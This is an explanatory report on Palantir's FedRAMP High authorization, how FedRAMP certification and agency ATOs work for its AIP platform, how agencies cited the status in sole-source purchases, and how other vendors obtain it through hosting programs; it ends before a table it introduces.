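# Palantir's FedRAMP High Authorization and Its Government AI Platforms

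## What FedRAMP High is and what Palantir's authorization covers

Palantir Technologies is an American data-analytics company whose first clients were US intelligence agencies. Its software brings an organization's records together so that staff can search, analyze and act on them. A newer product, the Artificial Intelligence Platform (AIP), connects those records to large language models. On 3 December 2024, Palantir announced that its federal cloud service, including AIP, had received FedRAMP High authorization, the strictest security level the US government sets for cloud systems that hold unclassified data.

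The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) lets agencies reuse security assessments of cloud products, so that each agency doesn't have to gather all the evidence itself. The program dates from 2011 and works with agencies and outside assessors to measure products against a common set of security requirements, according to *Modernizing the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP)*, a memo from the White House Office of Management and Budget.

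### How a service reaches FedRAMP High

Before any vendor is involved, an agency rates its system low, moderate or high under a federal standard called FIPS 199. The rating depends on how much harm would follow if the agency's data leaked, were altered or became unavailable. A high rating means the harm could be severe or catastrophic.

Each FedRAMP level has a baseline, which is a list of controls that the provider has to implement and maintain. A control is a named safeguard that an assessor can check. FedRAMP's *Rev5 Control Guidance* lists access control, configuration management and incident response among the control families. The controls come from the fifth revision ("Rev5") of a catalog published by NIST, the US standards agency. FedRAMP's *Rev 5 Transition Overview Presentation* lists 410 controls in the High baseline, 323 in Moderate and 156 in Low. Some controls also have "enhancements",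 which set more specific expectations for riskier systems. The totals may change, since FedRAMP opened proposals to revise the baselines in March 2026.

The provider documents how its service meets each control, and an independent assessor tests the service. The provider then uses the findings to write a plan of action and milestones, which lists the weaknesses it still has to fix. FedRAMP reviews the package. For services on the Rev5 track, including Palantir's, FedRAMP describes the result as a point-in-time assessment based mainly on a review of filed paperwork.

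At this point no agency has permission to use anything. That takes an authorization to operate (ATO), the agency's own formal decision to accept the risk of running a system, and FedRAMP puts the division of labor bluntly: "FedRAMP does not grant ATOs." FedRAMP's *Initial Agency Authorization* sets out what the agency has to do:

1. Describe the intended use and the data, draw a boundary around its own system and categorize that system.
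2. Compare the packages of certified services, checking which features and third-party resources each assessment covered.
3. Confirm that the service can work with the agency's logins, logging and data-protection settings.
4. Configure the service and test that configuration.
5. Have an official sign the ATO, which records the approved use, the restrictions and the remaining risk.

The agency may treat the provider's package as adequate evidence for the provider's share of the work. A second agency can reuse the same package, so the evidence does not have to be produced twice, but that agency must still go through these steps for its own system and issue its own ATO.

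Monitoring continues as long as the service stays listed. FedRAMP's *What happens if a cloud service offering (CSO) loses its agency customers* lists the monthly duties as an updated action plan, an inventory, vulnerability scan files and any deviation requests, with a full assessment once a year. FedRAMP's *Initial Outcome from RFC-0024 Rev5 Machine-Readable Packages* (2026) gives April 2027 as the expected date for a new process that replaces part of the monthly reporting. From November 2027, providers at the High level will also have to supply their full security documentation in machine-readable form, a heavier requirement than at lower levels.

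### From "authorized" to "certified"

Until 2026, FedRAMP called its own review an "authorization," the same word agencies use for the ATO. In a January 2026 proposal to change this, FedRAMP said that because of the overlap, vendors mistook a FedRAMP authorization for a government-wide ATO, federal employees often believed they could use any authorized service without agency oversight, and some security officials adopted services without opening the package.

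FedRAMP dropped the proposal's numbered levels. *From Authorization to Certification*, by the cybersecurity firm Coalfire, reports that the final scheme has one label, "FedRAMP Certified", with four classes from A to D. The marketplace, FedRAMP's public catalog of cloud services, switched to the new labels on 4 May 2026, according to the program's changelog (FedRAMP, 2026). High became Class D, and the catalog now lists Palantir's service as "Class D (High)".

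The new label also has a narrower meaning than the old one. A class describes how much evidence a provider commits to supplying, and how often. FedRAMP stresses that it does not rank services by how secure they are. FedRAMP presumes that a Class D package is adequate for most agency systems at any impact level, particularly if the agency adds its own protections. It presumes that a Class C package, the old Moderate, is also adequate for some high-impact systems, but only if the agency adds such protections. An agency with a high-impact system therefore has a strong reason to prefer Class D, but the class alone doesn't determine whether a service is suitable.

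### What Palantir received in 2024

Palantir received two authorizations, one for *Palantir Federal Cloud Service* and one for *Palantir Federal Cloud Service – Supporting Services*. FedRAMP's marketplace entries date both to 19 November 2024, two weeks before the company's announcement.

The Palantir Federal Cloud Service (PFCS) delivers Palantir's own products to federal customers. PFCS Supporting Services (PFCS-SS) is a separately authorized environment for other companies' commercial software, which runs on Palantir's infrastructure and uses its management tools. Palantir hosts those companies through its FedStart program, which depends on PFCS-SS.

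The announcement named six offerings, AIP, Apollo, Foundry, Gotham, FedStart and Mission Manager, and described them as Palantir's entire range. Four of them matter most here:

- **Foundry** is the general data platform. It joins records from separate databases and gives staff tools to analyze them and build applications on top.
- **Gotham** does related work for defense and investigations. GovForum's *HHS awards one-year $17M contract to Palantir for Gotham Licenses* describes it as turning data of any type or volume into "a single, coherent data asset". The buyer there was the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), so its use isn't confined to the military and police.
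- **Apollo** installs and updates Palantir's software across the different environments where customers run it.
- **AIP** links language models to the data in the other platforms and to the actions staff can take there.

### The order of the approvals

Palantir's FedRAMP High authorization came fairly late. The company had released PFCS in 2019 with a FedRAMP authorization and a Defense Department approval at Impact Level 5 (IL5). On the department's scale for cloud services, IL4 and IL5 cover sensitive unclassified data, and IL6 covers data up to Secret. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) grants these approvals, called provisional authorizations.

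HHS sponsored that first FedRAMP authorization, which was at the Moderate level, according to FedScoop's *Palantir’s new FedRAMP certification is ‘critical’ to future work at civilian agencies*. Akash Jain, the Palantir executive leading the effort, told the outlet that High would come next. Reaching High took about five years, and Palantir received two other approvals in the meantime. In October 2022, DISA approved PFCS at IL6. Palantir was one of only three companies with a cloud offering at that level, alongside Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, according to a company release in AIwire's *Palantir Announces Expansion of Federal Cloud Service with DOD IL6 Accreditation* (2022). In April 2023, PFCS gained FedRAMP, IL4 and IL5 status on Microsoft's Azure cloud, according to Bloomberg Law's *Palantir Federal Cloud Services Reaches FedRamp Authorization* (2023).

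The Defense Department had cleared Palantir's cloud for Secret data two years before the company held FedRAMP's top level for unclassified data. This order is understandable because FedRAMP doesn't cover classified systems, and a DISA approval doesn't give a civilian agency a FedRAMP High package to reuse. The FedRAMP High authorization in late 2024 probably mainly benefited civilian agencies with high-impact systems.

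The latest authorization was also on the defense side. In February 2026 Palantir announced that DISA had authorized PFCS Forward, which extends the IL5 and IL6 approvals to hardware the customer chooses, from a full data center to a small unit in a vehicle. Customers still need an ATO, but inheriting Palantir's security package for the software shortens the process. The extension does not change the FedRAMP status.

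### The authorization boundary, seen through AIP

Every FedRAMP assessment has an authorization boundary, the set of software, infrastructure and connections that the assessor examined. The boundary is harder to picture for AIP than for ordinary office software, because a single AIP request can pass through several companies' systems.

Suppose a logistics officer asks AIP which warehouses will run short of a medicine next month. The system first checks permissions. Palantir attaches labels called "markings" to projects to tie data to particular organizations. According to Palantir's *Enable AIP features*, AIP works on a resource only if administrators have enabled AIP for every organization marking on its project. AIP then retrieves the relevant stock records. *AIP Core Concepts* (2026), an unofficial guide, lists building blocks for such a workflow that fetch records by filter, call a language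 model and apply an action.

The model call goes through a relay in Foundry, where the platform applies data governance, tracks usage and limits the rate of requests, according to Palantir's *LLM provider compatible APIs*. The model may run on Palantir's servers or on those of Microsoft, Amazon or Google. If the agency has built the workflow that way, AIP then writes the result into the live system as an action, such as a transfer order between two warehouses.

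Palantir's platform and its hosting fall within the PFCS assessment. The agency decides who gets access, which data AIP can reach and whether a transfer order needs a human signature, and those choices belong to its own system and its own ATO. The agency has to look up whether the outside model host is covered, because the boundary may include one host and leave out another. Since 2 November 2026, marketplace pages have had a tab that lists the third-party resources within a service's assessed scope and marks which of them hold a FedRAMP certification. The assessment covers the protection of data along this path, not the quality of the shortage forecast.

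FedRAMP is phasing out the boundary as a formal concept. From January 2027, Rev5 providers must move to a "Minimum Assessment Scope" by their next annual assessment. The new scope drops the single diagram of every service and data flow and lets providers present their systems at several levels of detail.

### Which models, and who reviews a new one

Palantir's *Supported LLMs*, the company's public list, runs to well over a hundred combinations of model and host. Its government columns follow the Defense Department's scale (IL2, the lowest level, then IL4 and IL5), and it has no column for FedRAMP High. The notes to the list do mention FedRAMP High for a handful of models, all in connection with defense contractors. These are the cases the notes spell out:

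| Model | Host | Government availability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna and Terra (OpenAI) | Microsoft Azure | IL2, IL4, IL5 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna and Terra (OpenAI) | Amazon Bedrock | IL4, IL5 |
| Grok 4.6, experimental (xAI) | Amazon Bedrock | IL2, IL4, IL5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Live, experimental (Google) | Google Vertex | IL2; IL4 for defense contractors under FedRAMP High; Defense Department IL4 and IL5 |
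| Gemini 4 Carbon and Hydrogen, experimental (Google) | Google Vertex | Same as Gemini 3.8 Live |
| Gemma 4 26B and 31B (Google) | Amazon Bedrock | IL4 for defense contractors under FedRAMP High; not Defense Department IL4 or IL5 |

The list therefore doesn't establish which models a civilian agency can use under FedRAMP High. Palantir's control panel shows the agency's administrators whether each model family is enabled, disabled or disallowed for their agency. They have to accept terms before enabling a disabled family. Once they have enabled an outside provider, though, Palantir may enable more eligible model families under the terms they accepted.

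Models change every few months, so the review of additions matters as much as the original assessment. Under the older procedure, described in FedRAMP's *Significant Changes*, adding a new model to an approved AI service counted as an "adaptive" change and needed approval from the agency's authorizing official. An assessor planned the testing, the official approved the plan, and the assessor tested the change after it went live and reported the results. For small changes, the official could accept a letter from the assessor instead.

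In February 2026 FedRAMP began replacing the requirement that vendors ask permission for changes with a requirement that they give notice. FedRAMP's *Delivering Significant Change* (2026) argued that having to ask permission for improvements had pushed vendors into building separate government versions of their products. FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026) set out the detailed rules in June. Adding a model to an approved AI service still counts as an adaptive change, provided that federal customer data doesn't reach a new service, but the provider now only has to notify its customers within ten business days after finishing.

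Under FedRAMP's rules, a change is "transformative" if it involves integrating a new third-party AI service that handles federal data differently, or training on that data. The provider must give notice at least 30 business days before such a change, confirm its final plans ten business days before it, and report again afterwards. FedRAMP recommends, but doesn't require, an outside review beforehand where human judgment is necessary.

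Under these definitions, a newer GPT model on an Azure service that AIP already uses would normally be an adaptive change, and a first connection to an unfamiliar model company would probably be transformative. The provider classifies the change itself and keeps records that FedRAMP can request. Rev5 providers could adopt the new rules from July 2026 and must adopt them from January 2027, with a grace period to June. Until then, either procedure may apply. Under the new procedure, a federal customer can learn of a new model in AIP after Palantir has added it.

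### How many agencies use it

In June 2026, the marketplace showed 18 authorizations and 23 reuses for PFCS, and 6 authorizations and 23 reuses for PFCS-SS. FedRAMP defines the authorization count on its product pages as the total number of letters, both first-time and reuse, in which agencies grant an authority to operate or to use the service. The 18 letters for PFCS don't show how many people use the service or what they use it for.

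The second figure is less clear, and two vendors' guides explain it differently. Ignyte, a compliance software company, takes it as the number of times agencies have reused the security package for further authorizations. Knox Systems' *FedRAMP Marketplace Explained* includes the ATOs of other products that depend on the service. Knox Systems' explanation fits the numbers better. If the 18 letters include the first one, agencies can have reused the PFCS package at most 17 times, and the PFCS-SS package at most five. Counting products that run on Palantir's infrastructure would explain how both figures reach 23. The 23 would then not represent 23 further agencies buying Palantir's software.

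Later comparisons will be harder because FedRAMP stopped showing reuse counts publicly on 17 July 2026 and has also removed the authorizing agency's name from product pages. FedRAMP's pages for individual agencies are another source. For example, the *Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health* page lists PFCS.

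## How agencies have used the authorization to justify buying from Palantir

US agencies normally have to let suppliers compete for a purchase. An agency that wants to buy only from Palantir has to explain why in writing, and agencies have cited its FedRAMP High authorization in several of these explanations. In some purchases every supplier had to have the authorization, and in others it was one of several points in Palantir's favor. Some of the largest purchases don't appear to depend on it.

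### The rules for buying from one supplier

Many of these purchases run through the Federal Supply Schedule, a set of government-wide contracts whose prices the General Services Administration (GSA) has already accepted as reasonable. To limit a schedule order to one supplier, an agency writes a limited-sources justification. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Limiting sources* allows three grounds:

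- The need is urgent, and the usual procedure would delay it unacceptably.
- Only one source can meet the need, because the product is unique or highly specialized.
- The work follows logically from an earlier schedule order. An agency can't use this ground if it placed the earlier order without competition.

A security credential counts only as support for one of the three grounds, usually as evidence that other suppliers can't do the job or can't do it in time.

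The agency must also describe its market research and any steps it may take to open the next purchase to other vendors. If a civilian agency is spending more than $90 million, its senior procurement executive must approve the document. The agency normally has to publish it within 14 days of the award, with an exception for national security.

A blanket purchase agreement (BPA) is a standing agreement that lets an agency place orders as needs come up. Its ceiling is a limit on those orders, not money already spent. With a single-supplier BPA, an agency can make its main case for buying without competition once and then order for years. But GSA's current rules, in *Ordering under the Federal Supply Schedule*, require a yearly written check that the BPA is still the best value.

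GSA has also stopped requiring agency heads to approve single-supplier schedule BPAs above $100 million. The change took effect on 3 November 2025, according to the National Law Review's *Revolutionary FAR Overhaul* (2025). The Agriculture Department published its justification for a $300 million Palantir BPA the following month, and the Department of Homeland Security signed one with a $1 billion ceiling in February 2026.

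### ICE's case system: High as a requirement

FedRAMP High mattered most at Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). ICE agents keep their investigations in Investigative Case Management (ICM), which runs on Palantir's software. In June 2025 ICE announced that it expected to buy the next version from Palantir without competition. OrangeSlices' *DHS to sole-source Investigative Case Management (ICM) system contract to Palantir* reproduces the notice.

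ICE set ten minimum requirements, one of which was a FedRAMP High hosting environment. The others included case management and analytics on a single platform, capacity for at least 5,000 simultaneous users, and a supplier that would take full responsibility for moving the old data. ICM was approved only at Moderate. ICE wrote that it had to move to High "to comply with security requirements" but didn't name those requirements. It also wrote that it needed the new system by September 2026.

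Palantir had held FedRAMP High for seven months by then, but ICM was still at Moderate. Although the company's authorization made a High environment available, ICE still needed someone to upgrade or replace ICM.

ICE's argument against the other suppliers was mostly about time. Palantir estimated the work would take ten months, while other companies had estimated at least 18 to 24. The deadline was about 15 months away, so only Palantir could meet it.

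The arithmetic is right, but the result depends on the date from which ICE started counting. The agency held an industry day in June 2023 and issued a request for information in July 2024, which drew more than fifty responses. A supplier that needed 18 months could have met the deadline if it had started by the end of March 2025, eight months after that request. ICE spent those months on market research, which may have been worthwhile but used up the time in which a competitor could have delivered.

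The requirement then seems to have become stricter. In January 2026 ICE published a further notice and gave companies ten days to respond. According to the summary in HigherGov's commercial listing, *U.S. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) Investigative Case Management (ICM)*, the solution must have FedRAMP High certification on the first day of the contract. That would exclude a supplier that planned to obtain the certification while building the system. The summary isn't fully reliable, since it also gives April 2025 as the end date for the work, nine months before the notice.

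### From one case system to a whole department

On 12 February 2026, the Department of Homeland Security signed a blanket purchase agreement for Palantir licenses, maintenance and implementation across the department. The agreement allows orders of up to $1 billion over five years but committed no money at signing, according to the federal procurement database (FPDS, 2026). HigherGov later showed orders totaling about 10% of that limit.

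The FPDS record lists the extent of competition as "Full and Open Competition" but further down says "Only One Source - Other", which seems contradictory. The first label matches the one for the underlying schedule contract, and GSA's rules count schedule buying as competitive by definition. The second describes this $1 billion agreement itself, for which the department received one offer. A count of uncompeted awards based only on the first label would miss the agreement.

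ICE's requirements carried over into the department-wide purchase. Govly's *DHS Blanket Purchase Agreement for Palantir Investigative Case Management System* (2026), a summary of the justification, describes an investigative case system that must have FedRAMP High authorization and be ready by September 2026. These terms fit ICM closely, but they are a weaker argument for buying Palantir software for other parts of the department, which may have different data and no such deadline.

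Govly dates the posting to 14 May 2026, three months after the department signed. The department missed the 14-day limit unless it had already published the document elsewhere or had a national-security reason to withhold it. Companies that wanted to dispute the reasoning would have seen it only after orders could begin.

The September deadline was tight for Palantir too. In June 2026, ICE paid the company about $45.8 million to modernize the case system, according to *ICE cancels a $5 million to $10 million visa-vetting competition* (Tang, 2026). Ten months of work starting in June would end in April 2027. Palantir may have started under earlier orders. If it hadn't, then like the competitors ruled out by the deadline, it would not finish in time.

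### Did High win new work at ICE?

The authorization mostly helped Palantir keep an existing customer. Palantir has worked with ICE since 2010, according to an internal company document that 404 Media published. In an earlier justification for the same case system, ICE (2019) pointed out that ICM was built on Gotham, Palantir's proprietary product, and configured for ICE's investigators. ICE didn't cite FedRAMP High because Palantir didn't have it yet.

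The work was also growing before ICE made High a requirement. A 2022 order to run and improve ICM was initially worth up to $95.9 million and is now worth up to $159.4 million, according to HigherGov. In April 2025 ICE proposed using that order to buy a prototype of ImmigrationOS, a system for managing immigration cases from identification to removal.

Still, Palantir probably needed the authorization to keep ICM. Once ICE required High, a supplier with only Moderate would have failed one of the ten minimum requirements, however long it had worked there. The authorization also made Palantir eligible for additional work, because the replacement for ICM adds a central store intended for all of the investigators' law enforcement data. Palantir's long history with ICE and the cost of moving away from its software better explain why ICE chose it over other companies.

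### Agriculture: High as an advantage

The Agriculture Department used FedRAMP High differently. In December 2025 it published its justification for a three-year, $300 million BPA to support the National Farm Security Action Plan. According to Sweetspot's *Sole Source Justification for USDA NFSAP Implementation BPA*, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The department's need is urgent.
2. Palantir already has FedRAMP High, IL4 and IL5, and its software already works with the department's systems.
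3. Other vendors would need to obtain similar certifications, which would cause significant delay and cost.
4. No other vendor offers the same combination of data integration, real-time analytics and links to the department's systems.
5. Palantir is therefore the most viable choice.

The third premise is the weakest. It favors Palantir over vendors with no High authorization, but other AI vendors hold one too. It also assumes that the work needs all of these credentials, and a civilian department doesn't ordinarily need the Defense Department's IL4 and IL5 authorizations to store farm records. Those authorizations may reassure its security staff, but a competitor without them could still be suitable.

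The claim of urgency is hard to assess across the whole agreement. The first order covered both the farm security plan and "One Farmer, One File", a project to merge old record systems so that farmers can get benefits in one place, according to FedScoop's *Agriculture Department kicks off $300M Palantir deal on IT, national security work*. The agriculture secretary has said the department had been trying to merge those records for years, which makes it harder to argue that there was no time for a competition.

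The point about existing systems is stronger, because a supplier with working connections to an agency's databases can start sooner than a newcomer. Palantir executives described One Farmer, One File to FedScoop as essentially a "continuation" of the company's work for the department. But this advantage comes from being the incumbent, so a newcomer with FedRAMP High wouldn't have it. FedRAMP High also doesn't make deployment immediate, because the department still needs its own ATO.

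The department made a similar argument for a much more ordinary product. Govly's *USDA Sole Source Procurement for Palantir Platform to Support ROOTS Tool* (2026) describes software that tracks whether employees have returned to the office and how full the buildings are. The reasons for choosing Palantir included FedRAMP High, IL5 and compatibility with existing systems. It's hard to see why attendance records would need protection designed for data whose loss could be catastrophic. The listing appeared 15 months after the executive order behind the tool, so the department had time to look at other products.

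### State: a different credential

The State Department's *Brand Name Justification* for its own Palantir BPA relies on IL6 and doesn't mention FedRAMP. It states that Foundry supports applications on both of the department's networks, OpenNet and ClassNet, and that IL6 was mandatory for hosting secret-level data. FedRAMP High couldn't have met this requirement.

IL6 rules out more products than High does, but State also cited two other reasons for choosing Foundry. The first was Foundry's "ontology", which maps data to real-world objects such as buildings or shipments. The second was Foundry's ability to write changes back into other systems, which the medical bureau, for example, uses to keep the department's official inventory up to date.

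The figures in State's market research are inconsistent. The department received 42 responses to a request for information in August 2024. It reported that 19 didn't follow the submission rules, another 21 failed mandatory requirements, and two others failed core technical ones. That accounts for all 42, yet officials then reviewed "the remaining three vendor responses" and found that only Palantir's product qualified. This may be a counting error, or some responses may appear in two categories. Either way, a sole-source purchase depends on how many companies came close to qualifying, and a reader can't tell that from the document.

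### Purchases that don't appear to rest on security status

The Army has the largest Palantir agreement, which combined 75 contracts in 2025 and is worth up to $10 billion over ten years. According to Axios' *Palantir's $10 billion Army contract continues its D.C. win streak*, the Army wanted faster deliveries and no middleman fees, and it complained in solicitation documents about the cost of managing dozens of separate Palantir purchases. The article does not list a security credential among the Army's reasons.

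In December 2024, just after Palantir announced FedRAMP High, the Army published a notice of a sole-source award for Army Vantage, its Palantir-built data platform, with a ceiling of $618.9 million. The Army's stated reason, in the notice republished by SAM Daily (2024), was that Palantir holds proprietary rights and has no authorized resellers.

In August 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg signed a one-page memo titled "Funding Palantir", directing officials to provide up to $243.9 million for Palantir services through March 2027 and to look for further funding through 2028. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon’s nascent BOND program informed Feinberg’s new ‘Funding Palantir’ memo* (2026) reports that he didn't identify the products or where the money would come from. Defense One's *Pentagon hands Palantir up to $244M in no-bid work* (2026) reports that he gave none of the usual reasons for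 avoiding competition. A Pentagon official told DefenseScoop that the memo was a standard "planning directive" and that the department issues similar ones for other companies. A planning memo isn't a contract and needn't contain a legal justification, but naming the supplier and the amount first still leaves contracting officers little reason to look for alternatives.

ICE also gave little explanation for its latest decision to use Palantir. In October 2026 it canceled a planned competition for the system that holds visa-screening case records and decided to move the work to Foundry. Tang reports that the five-page justification didn't include a cost or schedule, or assess why ICE chose Palantir. The existing contractor, Steampunk, received $1.65 million to keep the old system running for up to two years while ICE looks for a contractor for the migration.

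### Did the authorization increase Palantir's government sales?

Palantir's US government revenue was $809 million in the second quarter of 2026, up 90% from a year earlier, Defense One reports from the company's results. The evidence linking this growth to the authorization in late 2024 is weak.

Sales to businesses grew faster, with US commercial revenue rising 149% in the same quarter (Fortune, 2026). In the third quarter, Palantir's total revenue reached $2.31 billion, and its US commercial revenue passed its US government revenue for the first time (Dina, 2026). Most businesses don't need a FedRAMP-authorized supplier, so something other than FedRAMP was driving demand for the company's software, and it probably affected government buyers too.

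The timing also doesn't fit well with the idea that the authorization drove Palantir's growth. The company's overall growth rate has risen every quarter since the second quarter of 2023, when it was 13%, according to The Information (2026), so the acceleration started more than a year before the authorization. These company-wide figures could hide a jump in civilian government sales after 2024. The $809 million doesn't show whether there was one, because it combines civilian agencies with defense customers, many of whom rely on the Impact Levels instead.

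Agencies were also buying from Palantir without competition before it had FedRAMP High. In September 2024, for example, an agency ordered Gotham licenses on the ground that only one source was available, according to the federal notice *Limited Source Justification* (2024). Uncompeted buying has since grown across the government, from 12.6% of awards in the first half of 2025 to 14.8% in the first half of 2026, according to Defense One. Palantir would have benefited from that trend even without FedRAMP High.

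Measuring the authorization's effect would mean comparing Palantir's sales before and after November 2024 for only those civilian systems that require High. ICM is the best single example, and it mostly shows Palantir keeping a customer. The contract files are not enough to put a dollar figure on the effect, but they suggest that the authorization removed an obstacle in some civilian purchases and gave officials another argument for buying from Palantir in others.

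### The dispute over buying without competition

The agencies' best argument is that replacing a working system is slow and can fail. Tang recounts that ICE's investigators spent more than $150 million on their own analytics platform, RAVEn, before an inspector general found that agents in six of the eleven field offices examined had largely stopped using it. Tang otherwise criticizes the visa-records decision but considers it sound engineering to consolidate on a platform that works. Buying centrally can also save money. State expected its BPA to bring volume discounts and a clearer view of what its bureaus were spending.

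Critics worry about the cumulative effect of these purchases. Tang argues that each system an agency moves to Palantir makes the next move cheaper and leaving harder. The rules partly prevent this, since an agency can't use the follow-on ground to extend an order it never competed. But it can claim again that only one source is capable, which becomes easier to support as more of its data and staff training depend on the same supplier. About half of the $3.2 billion agencies have committed to Palantir since 2024 came through uncompeted contracts, according to figures Defense One took from the data firm GovTribe.

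In their justification, State Department officials praised Foundry for letting them switch between AI models from different companies, which reduces their dependence on any one model vendor. They cited this as a reason to buy the platform itself from a single company. To open future purchases to competition, they planned to publish the justification, consider any responses, and continue researching the market.

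## How other AI software vendors obtain the same status

The Agriculture Department chose Palantir partly because other vendors would need time to obtain similar certifications. A software company can reach FedRAMP High by putting its own cloud service through the assessment, or it can run its product inside another company's certified environment. Palantir sells such hosting through FedStart, so it earns money from other vendors' need for certification as well as from its own certification.

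### A vendor's own authorization

Traditionally, the vendor finds an agency that wants its product and works with that agency throughout the authorization process. An older guide, FedRAMP's *REV 4 CSP Authorization Playbook*, makes the agency responsible for reviewing the security package. The vendor pays for the independent assessment and handles the later reporting. Most vendors rent servers from a certified cloud, which takes care of the buildings and hardware, but they must secure everything they build on top.

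Obtaining the same status typically takes up to three years and costs more than $3 million, according to Irina Denisenko, the chief executive of Knox Systems (cited in Temkin, 2025, *Knox lands $6.5M to compete with Palantir in the federal compliance market*). Her figure includes audits and the salaries of security engineers. Knox sells hosting, so she has an interest in making the alternative look expensive.

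FedRAMP has also opened a faster process called 20x, which relies more on measurable security indicators and less on written descriptions. Perplexity, the AI search company, recently became the first to earn a Class C certification under the full 20x rules (Will, 2026, *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification*). OpenAI's ChatGPT holds a Class C certification from the pilot phase, and Google's Gemini for Government holds a Class B. Nearly 100 more products have started the process. But as of early November 2026, 20x had not produced any Class D certifications, so a vendor that needed High still had to use the older process or find a host.

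### How FedStart works

A vendor that joins FedStart goes through roughly these steps:

1. It signs a contract with Palantir. The price is private, and the $1 a month in AWS Marketplace's *Palantir FedStart* listing is a placeholder.
2. It packages its software in containers, which bundle a program with everything it needs to run. It also writes Helm charts, which are installation instructions for Kubernetes, the open-source system that manages the containers.
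3. Palantir's Apollo scans each release and checks it against compliance rules before installing it, according to Everfox's *Palantir accelerating software adoption* (2025).
4. The software runs on servers that Palantir manages. For Knightscope, a maker of security robots, these are in Amazon's government cloud, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Knightscope joins Palantir's FedStart Program to enter U.S. federal marketplace* (2025).
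5. Each agency that wants the product issues its own ATO. Knightscope gets Palantir's help with this step as part of its agreement.

The vendor "inherits" the controls that Palantir already meets, which means that it can rely on Palantir's safeguards and evidence instead of producing its own. Palantir's *The Future of GovTech* (2023), a FedStart brochure, lists encryption, scanning, boundary protection, change management and incident response among them. The work divides up approximately like this:

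| Task | Own authorization | Hosted |
|---|---|---|
| Buildings and hardware | Cloud provider | Cloud provider |
| Encryption, network protection, scanning | Vendor | Host |
| Security of the application's own code, passwords and user permissions | Vendor | Vendor |
| Regular reporting and assessments | Vendor | Mostly the host |
| Approval for use in an agency's system | Agency | Agency |

In the brochure, Palantir claims that FedStart meets "every control" for FedRAMP and IL5. That can be true of the environment but not of all the software running in it, because Palantir can't write secure code on a vendor's behalf. Knox claims less for its own platform. ExecutiveBiz (2026) reports that, in a joint release with RapidFort, which supplies pre-secured software components, Knox said vendors inherit 60% to 80% of the controls on the first day. If that holds at the High level, a vendor still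 has to address 82 to 164 of the 410 controls.

### Hyperscience and Manifest

Hyperscience makes software that turns forms and other documents into data. On 17 December 2024, Hyperscience (2024) announced that it had achieved FedRAMP High through FedStart. The company was already working for the Department of Veterans Affairs, where its software helps process benefit claims, and for the Social Security Administration, where it compares documents in disability cases. The authorization allowed it to offer its platform as a cloud service to agencies with this kind of sensitive data.

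Hyperscience made its announcement four weeks after FedRAMP certified PFCS-SS, the environment that FedStart uses. It had probably prepared its software while that review was still going on, so the four-week gap is a poor measure of how long hosting takes. The company also said it had implemented "all 421 required security controls". The High baseline had 421 controls under the previous revision of the catalog, and Palantir would implement many of them under FedStart's model.

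Manifest (2025) announced the same status three weeks later, only three years after the company launched. Its product keeps inventories of the components in software and AI systems, so an agency can quickly find out whether it is running a component with a known flaw.

Both companies said they had achieved FedRAMP High authorization. Because they used Palantir's environment to get it, their status depends on Palantir keeping its own certification and on their contracts with Palantir.

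### Anthropic and FedStart

A model developer can sell agencies access to its model, an application that staff use directly, or both. Agencies can use Anthropic's Claude models through Amazon's and Google's certified clouds without FedStart, but Anthropic joined FedStart in April 2025 to offer them the Claude application.

Palantir announced that the application would run on Google Cloud at FedRAMP High and IL5 and could use models served by either Amazon or Google. The announcement didn't include a price or contract length. Anthropic was the first vendor to use FedStart on Google's servers, according to Google Cloud.

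At the time, Anthropic had already shown interest in getting its own authorization and was using a host in the meantime, according to FedScoop's *Palantir, Anthropic, Google deepen ties on government AI use with Claude partnership*. In September, Anthropic's head of public sector said that "any agency that requires FedRAMP High" can use Claude for Government, the version Anthropic sells directly, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic adds Fable 5.1 to Claude for Government* (2026). The article doesn't identify the product's host, so it's unclear whether Anthropic still relies on FedStart. By November 2026, Anthropic had a product in the 20x process, Will reports.

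A security authorization doesn't help much if the government objects to the vendor itself. In February and March 2026, President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered all agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and banned defense contractors from doing any business with the company (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). Palantir is a defense contractor, so the ban as worded would have covered FedStart. The General Services Administration removed Anthropic from its supply schedule but reinstated it after the court paused the president's directive on 26 March (GSA, 2026).

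Weekly users of Claude for Government have increased about eightfold since February, according to Anthropic's *Expanding our partnership with GSA to bring Claude to all levels* (2026). But Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said in October that Anthropic's AI had "already been replaced" at the Pentagon, as Stan reported in *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI* (2026).

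### Knox Systems, competitor and partner

Knox Systems competes with FedStart by hosting other companies' software in certified environments on Amazon's, Microsoft's and Google's clouds. Temkin dates its launch to 2024, while Knox Systems (2026) says it has held FedRAMP High since 2019. Knox probably took over an older environment, since FedRAMP lists one called Knox Systems under the company name CoSo Cloud. In September 2026 Knox announced an IL5 environment, sponsored by the Space Force, which lets it compete for defense work that FedStart could already host.

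One of its customers is Vannevar, whose AI software helps homeland security and law enforcement staff detect threats and analyze information. Knox Systems (2026) announced Vannevar's FedRAMP High authorization in June 2026. *Vannevar Earns FedRAMP High Authorization for AI-Driven Tech* (Edwards, 2026) reports that Vannevar said the process took months.

Knox promises authorization in 90 days or less. It claims to have obtained it in 45 days for Celonis, whose software reconstructs how work moves through an organization. Both figures come from the companies themselves, and the Celonis announcement doesn't include start and end dates for the work.

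Knox Systems used its announcement of the Celonis approval, *Knox Gets Celonis FedRAMP Authorized, Offering Agencies Alternative to Palantir*, to attack Palantir, presenting Celonis as a way for agencies to keep control of their data. In October 2026, however, Knox and Palantir announced a partnership. According to Prior (2026), in *Knox Systems And Palantir*, it combines Palantir's infrastructure with Knox's authorization service and is meant to give software companies a single path into civilian and defense agencies. Prior doesn't explain which company would host a given product or how the two would share the fees.

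### Would a rival have had to wait?

The Agriculture Department's justification named six possible alternatives to Palantir: Databricks, Snowflake, IBM, SAS, Salesforce and Alteryx. In May 2026, FedRAMP's marketplace listed products from at least five of these companies that agencies had authorized. The table gives one example for each company. The list shows a product's level only if the level is part of the product's name.

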